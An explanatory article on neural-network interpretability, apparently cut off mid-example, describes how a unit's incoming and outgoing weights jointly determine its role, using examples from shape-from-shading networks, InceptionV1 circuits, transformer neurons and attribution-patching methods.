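# How a neural network unit's connections determine its computational role

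## What is a unit, and why do both sides of its wiring matter?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness values of a photograph into a guess about what the photograph shows. The network is made of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers from the units that feed it, combines them into a single number and passes that number to the units it feeds. Every connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs its task well. Nobody assigns jobs to the units in the middle, so researchers who want to know what one of them does must work it out from its activity, its connections, or both.

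Looking only at what drives a unit can be misleading, as an experiment by Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) shows. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, they trained a small network to recover the curvature of a surface from a picture of its shading. At any point, a surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The network had to report both of these principal curvatures and their orientation, wherever the light came from.

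*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), a set of course notes from the year before, describes the design. The network had three layers. The bottom layer had 122 input units in two overlaid hexagonal arrays of 61. Each unit compared the brightness at the centre of a small patch of the image with the brightness around it, much as cells in the retina do, and the two arrays responded with opposite signs. The top layer had 24 output units in a grid of four rows and six columns. The columns stood for different orientations, and the rows for positive and negative values of the smaller and the larger curvature. The middle layer had 27 hidden units, so named because they neither receive the image directly nor give the answer. Sejnowski and Lehky chose in advance what the input and output units represented, and training determined what the hidden units did.

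The network was trained on 2,000 generated images of matte, parabolic surfaces that differed in curvature, orientation, position and lighting. Its weights began as small random numbers. After each image, a procedure called backpropagation calculated how each weight affected the error and adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce it. After about 40,000 presentations, the network's outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The task was somewhat simpler than real vision. Shading alone cannot distinguish a bump lit from one side from a hollow lit from the opposite side, so the light always came from above, and both curvatures of a surface always had the same sign.

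Most of the hidden units ended up with bands of positive and negative incoming weights lying side by side at some angle. A bar of light at that angle, falling on a positive band, would activate the unit. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had reported cells with this sort of preference in the cat's visual cortex in 1962, and neuroscientists generally assumed that such cells detect the edges of objects. Training had not shaped the hidden units to find edges, because Sejnowski and Lehky had kept sharp boundaries out of the training images. But anyone who had recorded the units' responses to bars and edges would have been tempted to call them edge detectors too.

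The weights leading out of the hidden units revealed the units' roles. Some units had outgoing weights that varied strongly from column to column of the output grid and little from row to row, so they supplied information about the direction of greatest curvature. Others showed the reverse pattern. One of these strongly inhibited the outputs for positive curvature and hardly distinguished between orientations, which made it useful for telling convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units had circular receptive fields and separated the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared in training runs that started from different random weights. Some other units had irregular receptive fields, and some developed no pattern of connections at all. About 20 hidden units were enough for full performance, and removing the extra ones did not reduce it.

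The network shows that a unit can have an edge-like response while doing a job other than edge detection. It leaves open whether cells in the visual cortex compute curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky offered that only as an alternative interpretation, which physiologists could test by showing animals curved surfaces. The hidden units' role was also unusually easy to infer, because they fed straight into outputs whose meaning the experimenters had chosen. In a network with dozens of layers, a unit mostly feeds other units whose roles are just as unclear. Even in this small network, Sejnowski and Lehky warned, groups of hidden units might together carry information that no single unit revealed.

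### The arithmetic of one unit

The calculation inside a standard unit fits on one line:

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers arriving at the unit, and w is the list of weights, one for each input. The dot product, w·x, multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The bias, b, is a constant that raises or lowers the total. The activation function, f, turns the total into the unit's output, a, which is called its activation. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Sejnowski and Lehky used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for very negative totals and levels off at 1 for large ones. The function has to bend in some way, because if every f were a straight line, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

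Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a unit with three inputs, a ReLU and no bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the incoming weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The total is

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666,

and since this is positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Nearly all of it comes from the third input. A neighbouring unit in the same example receives the same three inputs through the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its total is −3.018, so its output is zero. The two units share a formula and an input, and differ only in their incoming weights. A bias matters as well: with b = −1 the first unit would also have been silent on this input.

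A layer is a set of units that compute in parallel, usually from the same inputs. If their incoming weights form the rows of a matrix W, the layer's activations are a = f(Wx + b), where b contains one bias per unit. Units in the next layer multiply a unit's activation by its outgoing weights. For example, if the unit with activation 0.666 feeds two others through weights of 2 and −0.5, it excites the first by adding 1.332 to its total and inhibits the second by subtracting 0.333 from its total. Neither outgoing weight affected the unit's own activation of 0.666.

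In convolutional networks, a common design for images, units are grouped into channels. The units in a channel cover different positions in the image but share the same incoming weights, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call a whole channel a "neuron," while others use the word for a single position within it. Two papers may therefore seem to disagree about the number of neurons because they define the word differently.

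### Receptive and projective fields

A unit's receptive field is the pattern of network input that drives it. In the shape-from-shading network, plotting a hidden unit's incoming weights nearly showed its receptive field, because only one layer of weights separated the unit from the input array. This doesn't work for units higher up in a deep network, because their incoming weights multiply the activations of other units, and the image or text pattern that drives them depends on every layer below.

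A unit's projective field is the effect it has, through the units it feeds, on later units and on the output. Sejnowski and Lehky coined the term by analogy with the receptive field, because a hidden unit's function became clear only when they examined its outputs. Outgoing weights are the first step of a projective field, and in a deep network they may be a small part of it.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, still treat this pair of terms as the canonical framework for describing a single unit. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, combine the two fields into one quantity, the unit's contribution, meaning the share of the output that a stated method credits to it. They point out that most interpretability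 work studies activations, which reflect only the receptive field. In ResNet-50, an image classifier whose ReLUs keep every activation at zero or above, they found that contributions were both positive and negative, so a highly active unit could be lowering the network's score for the class in question, which a map of activations would not show.

### Units inside a transformer

Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which units are connected less directly. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then calculates something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication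 channel, since all layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, a definition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a unit in an early layer can affect one in a much later layer without help from the layers in between.

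Transformer layers come in two kinds. Attention layers, made up of parallel components known as heads, move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called feed-forward layers) work on each position separately, and these contain the neurons. Although many authors call any unit a neuron, the narrower use, for a unit in a transformer's MLP layer, keeps these apart from brain cells and from the units of image networks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the layer's output as a sum over its neurons. Leaving out biases, it is

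y = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

where x is the residual stream as the layer receives it. The vector k₁ holds the first neuron's incoming weights, and its dot product with x measures how well the stream matches the neuron's learned pattern. The vector v₁ holds the outgoing weights, and the neuron adds a multiple of it to the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) puts the same thing geometrically: each neuron reads along one direction of the stream and writes along another. Many recent models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the stream, pass one of them through the nonlinear function and multiply the results. As *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) sets out for models that handle both images and text, the product is then the neuron's activation, and the outgoing side works as before.

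Two neurons in different layers are therefore connected only through the stream, to the extent that the direction in which the earlier one writes lines up with the direction in which the later one reads. Multiplying the two sets of weights together gives the strength of this connection, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, by their count, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. Neurons must therefore share directions, and what a neuron reads rarely comes from a single source.

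### Ablation and circuits

The most direct way to learn whether a network depends on a unit is to remove it. In an ablation, the experimenter sets a unit or a weight to zero or another fixed value (the choice can change the result), runs the network again and compares the outputs. Feucht and Bau describe a case from a network that classifies photographs by scene. The researchers first looked for units whose top 1% of responses fell on regions of the picture that a separate program had labelled with a particular concept. One unit matched "snow". When they set it to zero, accuracy on the class "ski resort" dropped by 9 to 10%. The claim that the network uses a snow detector to recognise ski resorts needs both the match, which concerns the unit's receptive field, and the ablation, which concerns its projective field. In a second network, which generated pictures of churches, zeroing twenty units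 that matched "tree" removed more than half of the tree pixels. Neither result shows which connections carried the units' effects.

Circuit analysis traces those connections. A circuit is a small set of units, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable task. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a subgraph of the network and gives examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In one, a unit that detects cars takes input from earlier units that detect windows and wheels. Its weights are arranged so that windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom increase its activation. Once we know what the earlier units detect, we can work out from the weights how the car detector works. This is harder when units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

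The nodes of a circuit need not be single units. Studies of language models often take whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and draw a connection wherever one component reads what another writes to the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cautions that the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw this graph, which quantities they intervene on and how they measure the circuit's faithfulness to the full network. Two different circuits for the same behaviour therefore do not necessarily contradict each other.

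### The two halves of a role

A unit's role is both what it detects and how the network uses its output. The shape-from-shading units detected oriented patterns of light and dark, and the network used them to report curvature. Calling them "edge detectors" would have been a fair description of what they detected but a wrong guess about how the network used them.

Even careful work rarely gives equal attention to what a unit detects and how later units use it. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 are curve detectors. Six concern what the units detect. For these, they synthesised images that maximise the units' activity, collected photographs that activate them, drew artificial curves, rotated the photographs, read the incoming weights, and rebuilt the detectors by hand. The remaining argument concerns use, and is that the units they feed respond to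 circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. It happens to agree with the other six, so "curve detector" is a safe name for both what the units detect and how they are used.

In language models, what activates a unit often differs from what the unit makes the model write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) studied "features", which can be single neurons or directions in a model's activity found by an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. One feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either fact alone would mislead, but together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

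To see how common such mismatches are, they compared two machine-written descriptions for each of 100 autoencoder features in the language model Gemma-2. One description was based on the inputs that most strongly activate the feature, the other on the words its output vector promotes. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output description named a broader concept, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Every description in the sample had passed an accuracy test, so bad descriptions are less likely to explain the mismatches. But the test for output descriptions was a choice among three texts, which a worthless description would pass a third of the time, so the percentages are rough.

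A larger comparison supports this. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating inputs correctly predicted what would activate the neuron 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% for descriptions based on output vectors. Descriptions based on output vectors did better when the task was to recognise text that a model had written with a feature amplified. For features in Gemma-2's residual stream, they scored 56.5%, against 49.2% for descriptions based on activating inputs.

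Sometimes only the output half is available, as when no text in a reference dataset activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also took such features, described them by the words they promote or suppress, and used those words to write new prompts. The prompts activated 62% of these features in the residual stream but only 9.1% in MLP layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker followed by one of the words.

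In the equation for a unit, separate weights determine what the unit responds to and what its response does, so knowing one does not necessarily reveal the other. A hidden unit in the shape-from-shading network has 122 incoming weights and a bias, which fix its response to every possible image, and 24 outgoing weights, which fix how that response affects the output grid. If someone replaced all 24 outgoing weights with random numbers, the unit would respond to every image exactly as before, but its use would change completely. If they instead scrambled the 122 incoming weights, an activation of 0.5 would still push the outputs in the same way, but on different images. The equation permits any pairing of incoming and outgoing weights, so any fit between them has to come from training.

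## What can a unit detect, given the units that feed it?

A unit computes its output from the activations of the units that feed it. If two images produce the same activations in all of those units, the unit's output is the same for both, whatever weights training gives it. For example, a unit that receives only the average brightness of a patch cannot distinguish a fine checkerboard from an even grey of the same average brightness.

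The ReLU is a common source of such losses. It turns both a total of −0.1 and a total of −30 into zero, so later units receive the same value whether an image almost activated the unit or strongly inhibited it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this as a difficulty for studying inhibition by collecting the images that push a unit's total furthest below zero.

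The weighted sum discards information too. The unit from the previous section, with incoming weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, gave a sum of 0.666 for the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The inputs 1.21, 0.4 and 0.26 give the same sum because, after weighting, the rise in the first input exactly offsets the fall in the third. A later unit that depended only on this one would give the same output in both cases.

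### The flat boundary

If each input to a unit is an axis, every combination of inputs is a point in space. The points where w·x + b equals zero form a flat boundary between inputs that give a positive total and inputs that give a negative one. With two inputs the boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. The weights set its angle and the bias shifts it. A unit with a ReLU outputs zero on the negative side, and on the positive side its activation grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

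Many useful distinctions fit this pattern. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a unit with both weights at 1 and a bias of −1.5 has a positive total only when both inputs are on. Changing the bias to −0.5 makes the total positive when at least one is on. But no weights and bias make a unit turn on when exactly one of the inputs is on, a function called exclusive-or. To prove this, suppose that a threshold unit, which turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, could do it. It would have to satisfy four inequalities:

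- with both inputs off, the unit stays off: b ≤ 0
- with only the first on, it turns on: w₁ + b > 0
- with only the second on, it turns on: w₂ + b > 0
- with both on, it stays off: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and the last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no such unit exists. When the four points are plotted, the two "on" cases sit at opposite corners of a square and the two "off" cases at the other corners, and no straight line separates one pair from the other.

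The proof also covers a sigmoid or ReLU unit if we compare its activation with a cutoff, since neither function falls as the total rises. The proof can fail for a function that falls and then rises again, because one cutoff on its output may correspond to two parallel boundaries.

A threshold unit with two on-off inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The proportion falls quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. But extra inputs make it easier to sort a fixed set of examples. A unit with 500 inputs can split any 501 points into any two groups, provided the points do not line up in special ways. The limit therefore matters most when a unit has to respond correctly to many combinations of its inputs.

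One earlier unit is enough to remove the exclusive-or problem. Let h be a threshold unit that turns on only when both inputs are on, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 as above. Then give the final unit three inputs instead of two, and let it turn on when

x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 > 0.

With both inputs off, the total is −0.5. With exactly one on, it is 0.5. With both on, h is also on and subtracts 2, which brings the total back to −0.5. The final unit's boundary is still flat, but h adds a third axis to its input space. The "both on" case is separated from the other three along that axis, so a plane can now divide the cases with exactly one input on from those with both on or both off.

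The final unit still needs x₁ and x₂ as well as h. If h were its only input, it would receive zero both when neither x₁ nor x₂ is on and when exactly one is, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases. What a unit can detect therefore depends on which combinations the earlier units compute and which details they preserve.

### What a gate adds

The gated neurons of many recent language models get past the flat boundary in another way, by multiplying two readings of their input. A common gate function is Swish, defined as Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It is close to x for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones, and it always has the same sign as x. Suppose that the two readings are simply x₁ and x₂, and that each is either +1 or −1:

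| x₁ | x₂ | Swish(x₁)·x₂ | x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.73 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.27 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | +1 |

The neuron's activation has the same sign as x₁·x₂, which is negative exactly when the inputs differ, so its sign again gives exclusive-or. Writing the inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 only shifts and stretches the axes, so the four inequalities still show that a single threshold unit can't compute it. The gated neuron can because it has two flat boundaries, one for each reading. These cross and divide the space into four regions, and the activation is positive in two opposite ones.

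The sizes in the table are uneven, and stronger inputs make them more uneven. Swish(5) is about 4.97 and Swish(−5) is about −0.03, so a strongly negative gate reading nearly switches the neuron off. With a ReLU as the gate, the last two rows would both be zero and the neuron could not separate them. In a real model, each reading is a weighted sum over the whole residual stream, so a gate cannot restore a distinction that is missing from the stream. Researchers can sort gated neurons into classes by how the two sets of weights relate.

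### Reach and depth

A unit in a convolutional network takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, often three or five positions across. Two images that match inside the region feeding a unit produce the same activation in that unit, even if they differ everywhere else. A first-layer unit with a 3 × 3 pixel patch can detect a short edge but not a wheel 50 pixels wide.

Units in deeper layers take input from larger regions of the image. A second-layer unit with a 3 × 3 patch takes input from nine first-layer units, whose own 3 × 3 patches together span 5 × 5 pixels. A third such layer widens the region to 7 × 7. A layer whose units read k positions across adds (k − 1) × d pixels to the region's width, where d is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer it reads from. Convolutional networks also include pooling steps, which combine neighbouring positions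 into one and so increase d. If a 2 × 2 pooling step that halves the number of positions in each direction comes between the first two layers, the second layer's units cover 8 × 8 pixels instead of 5 × 5. A pooling step that keeps only the largest of four activations also loses the information about which position it came from.

This growth is visible in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found the car detector. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows synthetic images that strongly activate channels at successive depths. At layer 3a, the images are textures that repeat like tiles because each unit covers only a small region. At 3b, the textures are more complex but still local. Parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes, begin to appear at 4a, which follows a pooling step. By 4c, the images show wheels, houses, palm trees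 and dogs on leads. Covering a larger region cannot fully explain this change, because each layer also combines features in ways that the previous one could not.

Similarly, a neuron in a transformer can respond to an earlier word only if an attention head has already copied information about that word to the neuron's position.

### The car detector

The car detector is unit 447 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1. It takes strong input from three detectors in the previous layer, for car windows, wheels and car bodies. Because the network is convolutional, each input has a grid of weights, one for each position in the unit's patch, so the same part can excite the unit at one position and inhibit it at another. The unit can therefore favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Chris Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the body detector excites the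 unit almost everywhere, but especially in the lower part.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why it helps to arrange inhibitory weights by position, as well as excitatory ones. This version divides the patch into a top and a bottom half and leaves out the car's body. Windows have a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels have −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and the bias is −1.5. Each part detector outputs 1 if its part is present. A car has windows above and wheels below, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the unit is active. An upside-down car gives −3.5, and windows at the top without wheels give −0.5. A picture with windows and wheels in both halves, such as a heap of scrap, gives 2 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.5. The ReLU outputs zero for all three. If we replaced the two negative weights with zeros, the scrap heap would score 0.5, the same as the car.

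Even with inhibition, the unit only adds up evidence. If the wheel detector's output at the bottom were 2 instead of 1, the total would be 0.5 even with no windows in the picture. A single flat boundary can require both parts only if each part detector's response has an upper limit. Olah called the real unit's weights a "very simple, crude recipe" for a car.

Other units in InceptionV1 use the same kind of arrangement. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, which often marks an object's edge against a blurred background. Most of the weights into one such unit, in layer mixed3a, fall into two groups. The weights in one group excite the unit on the left and inhibit it on the right. The video channel Rational Animations, in a popular account of the research, describes a circle detector with a similar arrangement.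 A detector for the upper-left arc of a circle excites the circle detector from the upper left of the patch and inhibits it from the lower right, where that arc would curve the wrong way.

Detecting some objects requires more than one such arrangement. A dog may face left or right, and a unit that responded to a head on either side of a neck would also respond to a jumbled image with heads on both sides. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later units respond to either one. They say this gives the circuit some properties of exclusive-or. As in the example with h, earlier units separate the cases, so the final unit needs only a flat boundary to combine them.

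### Reading convolutional weights

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid of weights, which we can draw with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. One such grid connects an early curve detector in InceptionV1 to a later one for the same orientation. Its large positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore responds when the early detector is active at many points along a curve. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

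Such a grid means little until we know what the two channels detect. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) lists this need for context as one of three barriers to interpreting weights beyond the first layer. The other two are that units often interact indirectly and that there are too many weights to inspect. First-layer weights need no such context because they apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels.

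To supply the context, researchers usually label each channel with a feature visualisation, an image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the unit's activation. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares these images to variable names in a computer program. A picture of a car is easier to remember than "4c:447" and gives some evidence about the unit, but the weights are the actual instructions. An interpretation of the car detector is therefore only as reliable as the labels "window", "wheel" and "car body". To check those labels, researchers have to examine the weights of the part detectors, and they can continue in this way back to the image.

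Voss and colleagues also made a visualisation for the car unit. For each position in the unit's patch, they synthesised an image to match the combined weights from all input channels. These images formed a grid, with windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower. The method gives a quick overview of a unit, but it can fail when several unrelated features at one position excite the unit, because a single image must then represent all of them.

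Indirect interactions are harder to interpret. In parts of InceptionV1, a narrow "bottleneck" layer compresses many channels into a few before the main convolution, and those few channels are often polysemantic. Multiplying the weights on both sides of the bottleneck gives "expanded weights" from the wider layer before it, so researchers don't have to interpret the bottleneck channels. The same operation can reveal a pattern spread across several units. One unit in layer mixed3b takes its strongest input from detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these detectors together make the unit respond when the centre of its patch has no colour.

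Expanded weights leave out the nonlinear functions between layers, which sometimes matter a great deal. Suppose L and R measure the fine texture on the left and right of a patch. One unit computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and a third adds the two outputs. The third unit is active whenever the texture differs between the sides, so it detects a boundary in either direction. But without the ReLUs the total is (L − R) + (R − L) = 0, and the expanded weights from both L and R are zero. Someone reading only those weights would conclude that texture has no effect on the unit, when the unit depends only on texture. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector in InceptionV1. The failure is closely related to the exclusive-or problem, since multiplying the layers together replaces them with a single weighted sum.

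The third barrier is scale. A unit that reads 500 channels over a 5 × 5 patch has 12,500 incoming weights. One response is to look only at the largest weights. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers open any unit and see its 50 strongest connections to the layer before and the 50 strongest to the layer after, partly so they can check whether the published examples were cherry-picked. Another response is to compress the input channels into a few factors and draw those. Two factors, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, account for much of the wiring of a large group of high-low frequency detectors. But a factor can mix unrelated things, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small weights matter. Polysemantic units make this harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight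 between them stands for 25 connections that no one can examine separately.

### How far the researchers checked

With so much room for interpretation, it is easy to find a plausible explanation of what a unit detects. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) gives the example of a unit activated by photographs of dogs' heads. The unit might instead detect snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. A feature visualisation made these alternatives less likely, because the synthesised image combined eyes, snout and fur in roughly the layout of a head.

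Curve detectors received the most demanding checks, the seven already described. Olah and colleagues rebuilt these detectors by hand, with a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers using only their understanding of the circuit. The artificial detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is strong evidence that the algorithm the team read from the weights is sufficient to detect curves, although the trained units also have many smaller weights whose purpose the team could not explain.

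The car detector did not go through the same series of tests. The evidence that it detects cars is mainly its feature visualisation and how well its weights fit the labels of its inputs. That fit is unlikely to be chance, since nothing in the method forces windows to appear above wheels. But the unit could also have a second, rarer cause of activation among the weights that nobody examined.

Another way to test whether someone understands a circuit is to have them predict what happens when it is edited. When the team removed the unit that detects a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. In the same 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers.

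## What effect can a unit have, given the units it feeds?

A unit's outgoing weights set how strongly its activation affects the total input of each unit it feeds. To change the network's output, that effect must pass through those units and every later layer. How much of it passes through each unit depends on the slope of the activation function, which is how much the unit's output changes when its total input changes slightly. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its total input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an inactive unit blocks the effect completely.

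A path is a chain of connections that leads from the unit to the output. Multiplying all the weights and slopes along a path gives the effect of that path per unit of activation. Adding up the paths gives a first approximation to the unit's effect:

effect ≈ a × Σ (w₁ · s₁ · w₂ · s₂ · … · wₙ)

Here a is the unit's activation, Σ sums over all paths from the unit to the output, the w's are the weights on a path, and the s's are the slopes of the units it passes through. In a ReLU network, any path through an inactive unit contributes zero, and every other path contributes the product of its weights.

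The number of paths from a unit to the output multiplies with each layer. With two layers of 128 units between them, there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from the unit to each output unit. Backpropagation adds up the effects along these paths without listing them, by working backward from the output one layer at a time. The result is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, so many papers write the whole formula as "activation times gradient".

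### One unit, different effects

Suppose a unit h has an activation of 1 on three different images. It feeds a ReLU unit u through a weight of 2, and u feeds the output through a weight of 1.5. Another unit, g, also feeds u, through a weight of −3. There are no biases.

On the first image, g is off. The total in u is 2, so u is on, and the effect of h is 1 × 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3. On the second image, g has an activation of 1, which lowers the total in u to 2 − 3 = −1. This turns u off, so its slope is 0 and h has no effect. The activation of h and its outgoing weight are the same on both images, so nobody could tell the images apart by looking at h alone.

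On the third image, g has an activation of 0.5, the total in u is 0.5, and the output is 0.75. Because u is on, the formula again gives h an effect of 3. But switching h off would lower the output by only 0.75, because u reaches zero once h's activation falls by a quarter and cannot go lower. The formula therefore gives the correct effect for small changes to h but overstates the effect of removing it.

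A unit can also raise the output through one path and lower it through another. If h fed a second ReLU unit through a weight of 1, and that unit fed the output through a weight of −2, this path would lower the output by 2 on every image. The net effect of h would then be +1 on the first image and −2 on the second.

### How far the slopes can mislead

Researchers who study language models use a version of this formula to decide which components matter for a task. Ideally they would use activation patching, a form of ablation. They would replace a component's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, such as one with two names swapped, and record how the score of the right answer changes. This requires a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla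 for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by estimating each component's effect as the change in its activation times the gradient.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with the measured effects for fourteen model-task pairs. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. On a task with repeated names, one attention head in the small language model GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the estimate.

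The errors come mainly from later units, rather than from the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the component's own curvature to correct the estimates made them much worse. In the example with h and u, the formula also overstates the effect of removing h because of the curvature in u.

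Opposing paths cause another kind of error. In a transformer, a neuron affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that use its output. Kramár and colleagues point out that if these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can shrink the estimated total to a tiny fraction of the true one. For example, if the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, a 10% error that puts the indirect effect at −9.9 gives a total of 0.1 instead of 1. Two of the worst misses they examined involved this kind of cancellation, with direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as the total effects.

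One remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the estimates of the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that each component's error tends to be similar across prompts. In a task where models complete factual statements, corrections learned on some prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on other prompts by 75% to 79%. Another remedy is to take the slope at several points between the old activation and the new one. Zhang and Wang did this on the GPT-2 task and reduced the error from 18% to about 3%.

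### Complete Path Contribution

Taking slopes at many points gives a measure with no leftover error in the total. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) shows why this is needed with a small network that doubles its input and then caps the result. Suppose the cap is 1. With an input of 1, the doubled value is 2 and the output is 1. The slope at that point is zero, so activation times gradient gives the doubling unit no credit, although the output depends on it entirely. If the input instead rises gradually from 0 to 1, the output climbs at a rate of 2 until the input reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. Adding up the changes gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output.

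The starting point is called the baseline. For images it is often a black picture. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the gradual change from baseline to input to give each hidden unit a share of the output, which they named conductance. Complete Path Contribution, which Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, gives a share to each path from an input pixel to the output:

C(path) = ∫₀¹ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · d₁ · d₂ · … · d_L dα

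Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and i is the pixel where the path begins. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′). Each d is the rate at which one unit on the path changes with the unit before it, which for a standard unit is a weight times a slope. The product is therefore the same as in the first formula, except that it starts at the input and is integrated over the whole line.

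The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. This is because the total change in the output is the integral of its rate of change as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, that rate is the sum, over all paths, of the product inside the formula. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so the total change is the sum of the integrals for each path. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps, which leaves a small error.

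Adding the shares of all paths that pass through a unit therefore gives that unit's conductance, and adding the shares of all paths that pass through a channel gives the channel contribution that Melander and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues call this property hierarchical completeness. It lets them measure positive and negative effects on the same scale for units, connections and paths.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already defined a mathematically equivalent quantity in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They used it to study how a language model chooses between "run" and "runs". Most of the subject's influence travelled along one main path. A noun of the opposite number between subject and verb added a contribution with the opposite sign, without weakening the main path. The model chose the wrong verb form when the noun's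 contribution was the larger of the two. Liu and colleagues later added the comparison between levels and a way to search for the strongest paths.

### Two paths that cancel

Their smallest example has two inputs, a and b, and computes

d = a + b − a·b.

Each input feeds the output d directly. Each also feeds a middle unit, c, which multiplies the two inputs and passes the product to d with a weight of −1. If "off" is 0 and "on" is 2, the network computes exclusive-or.

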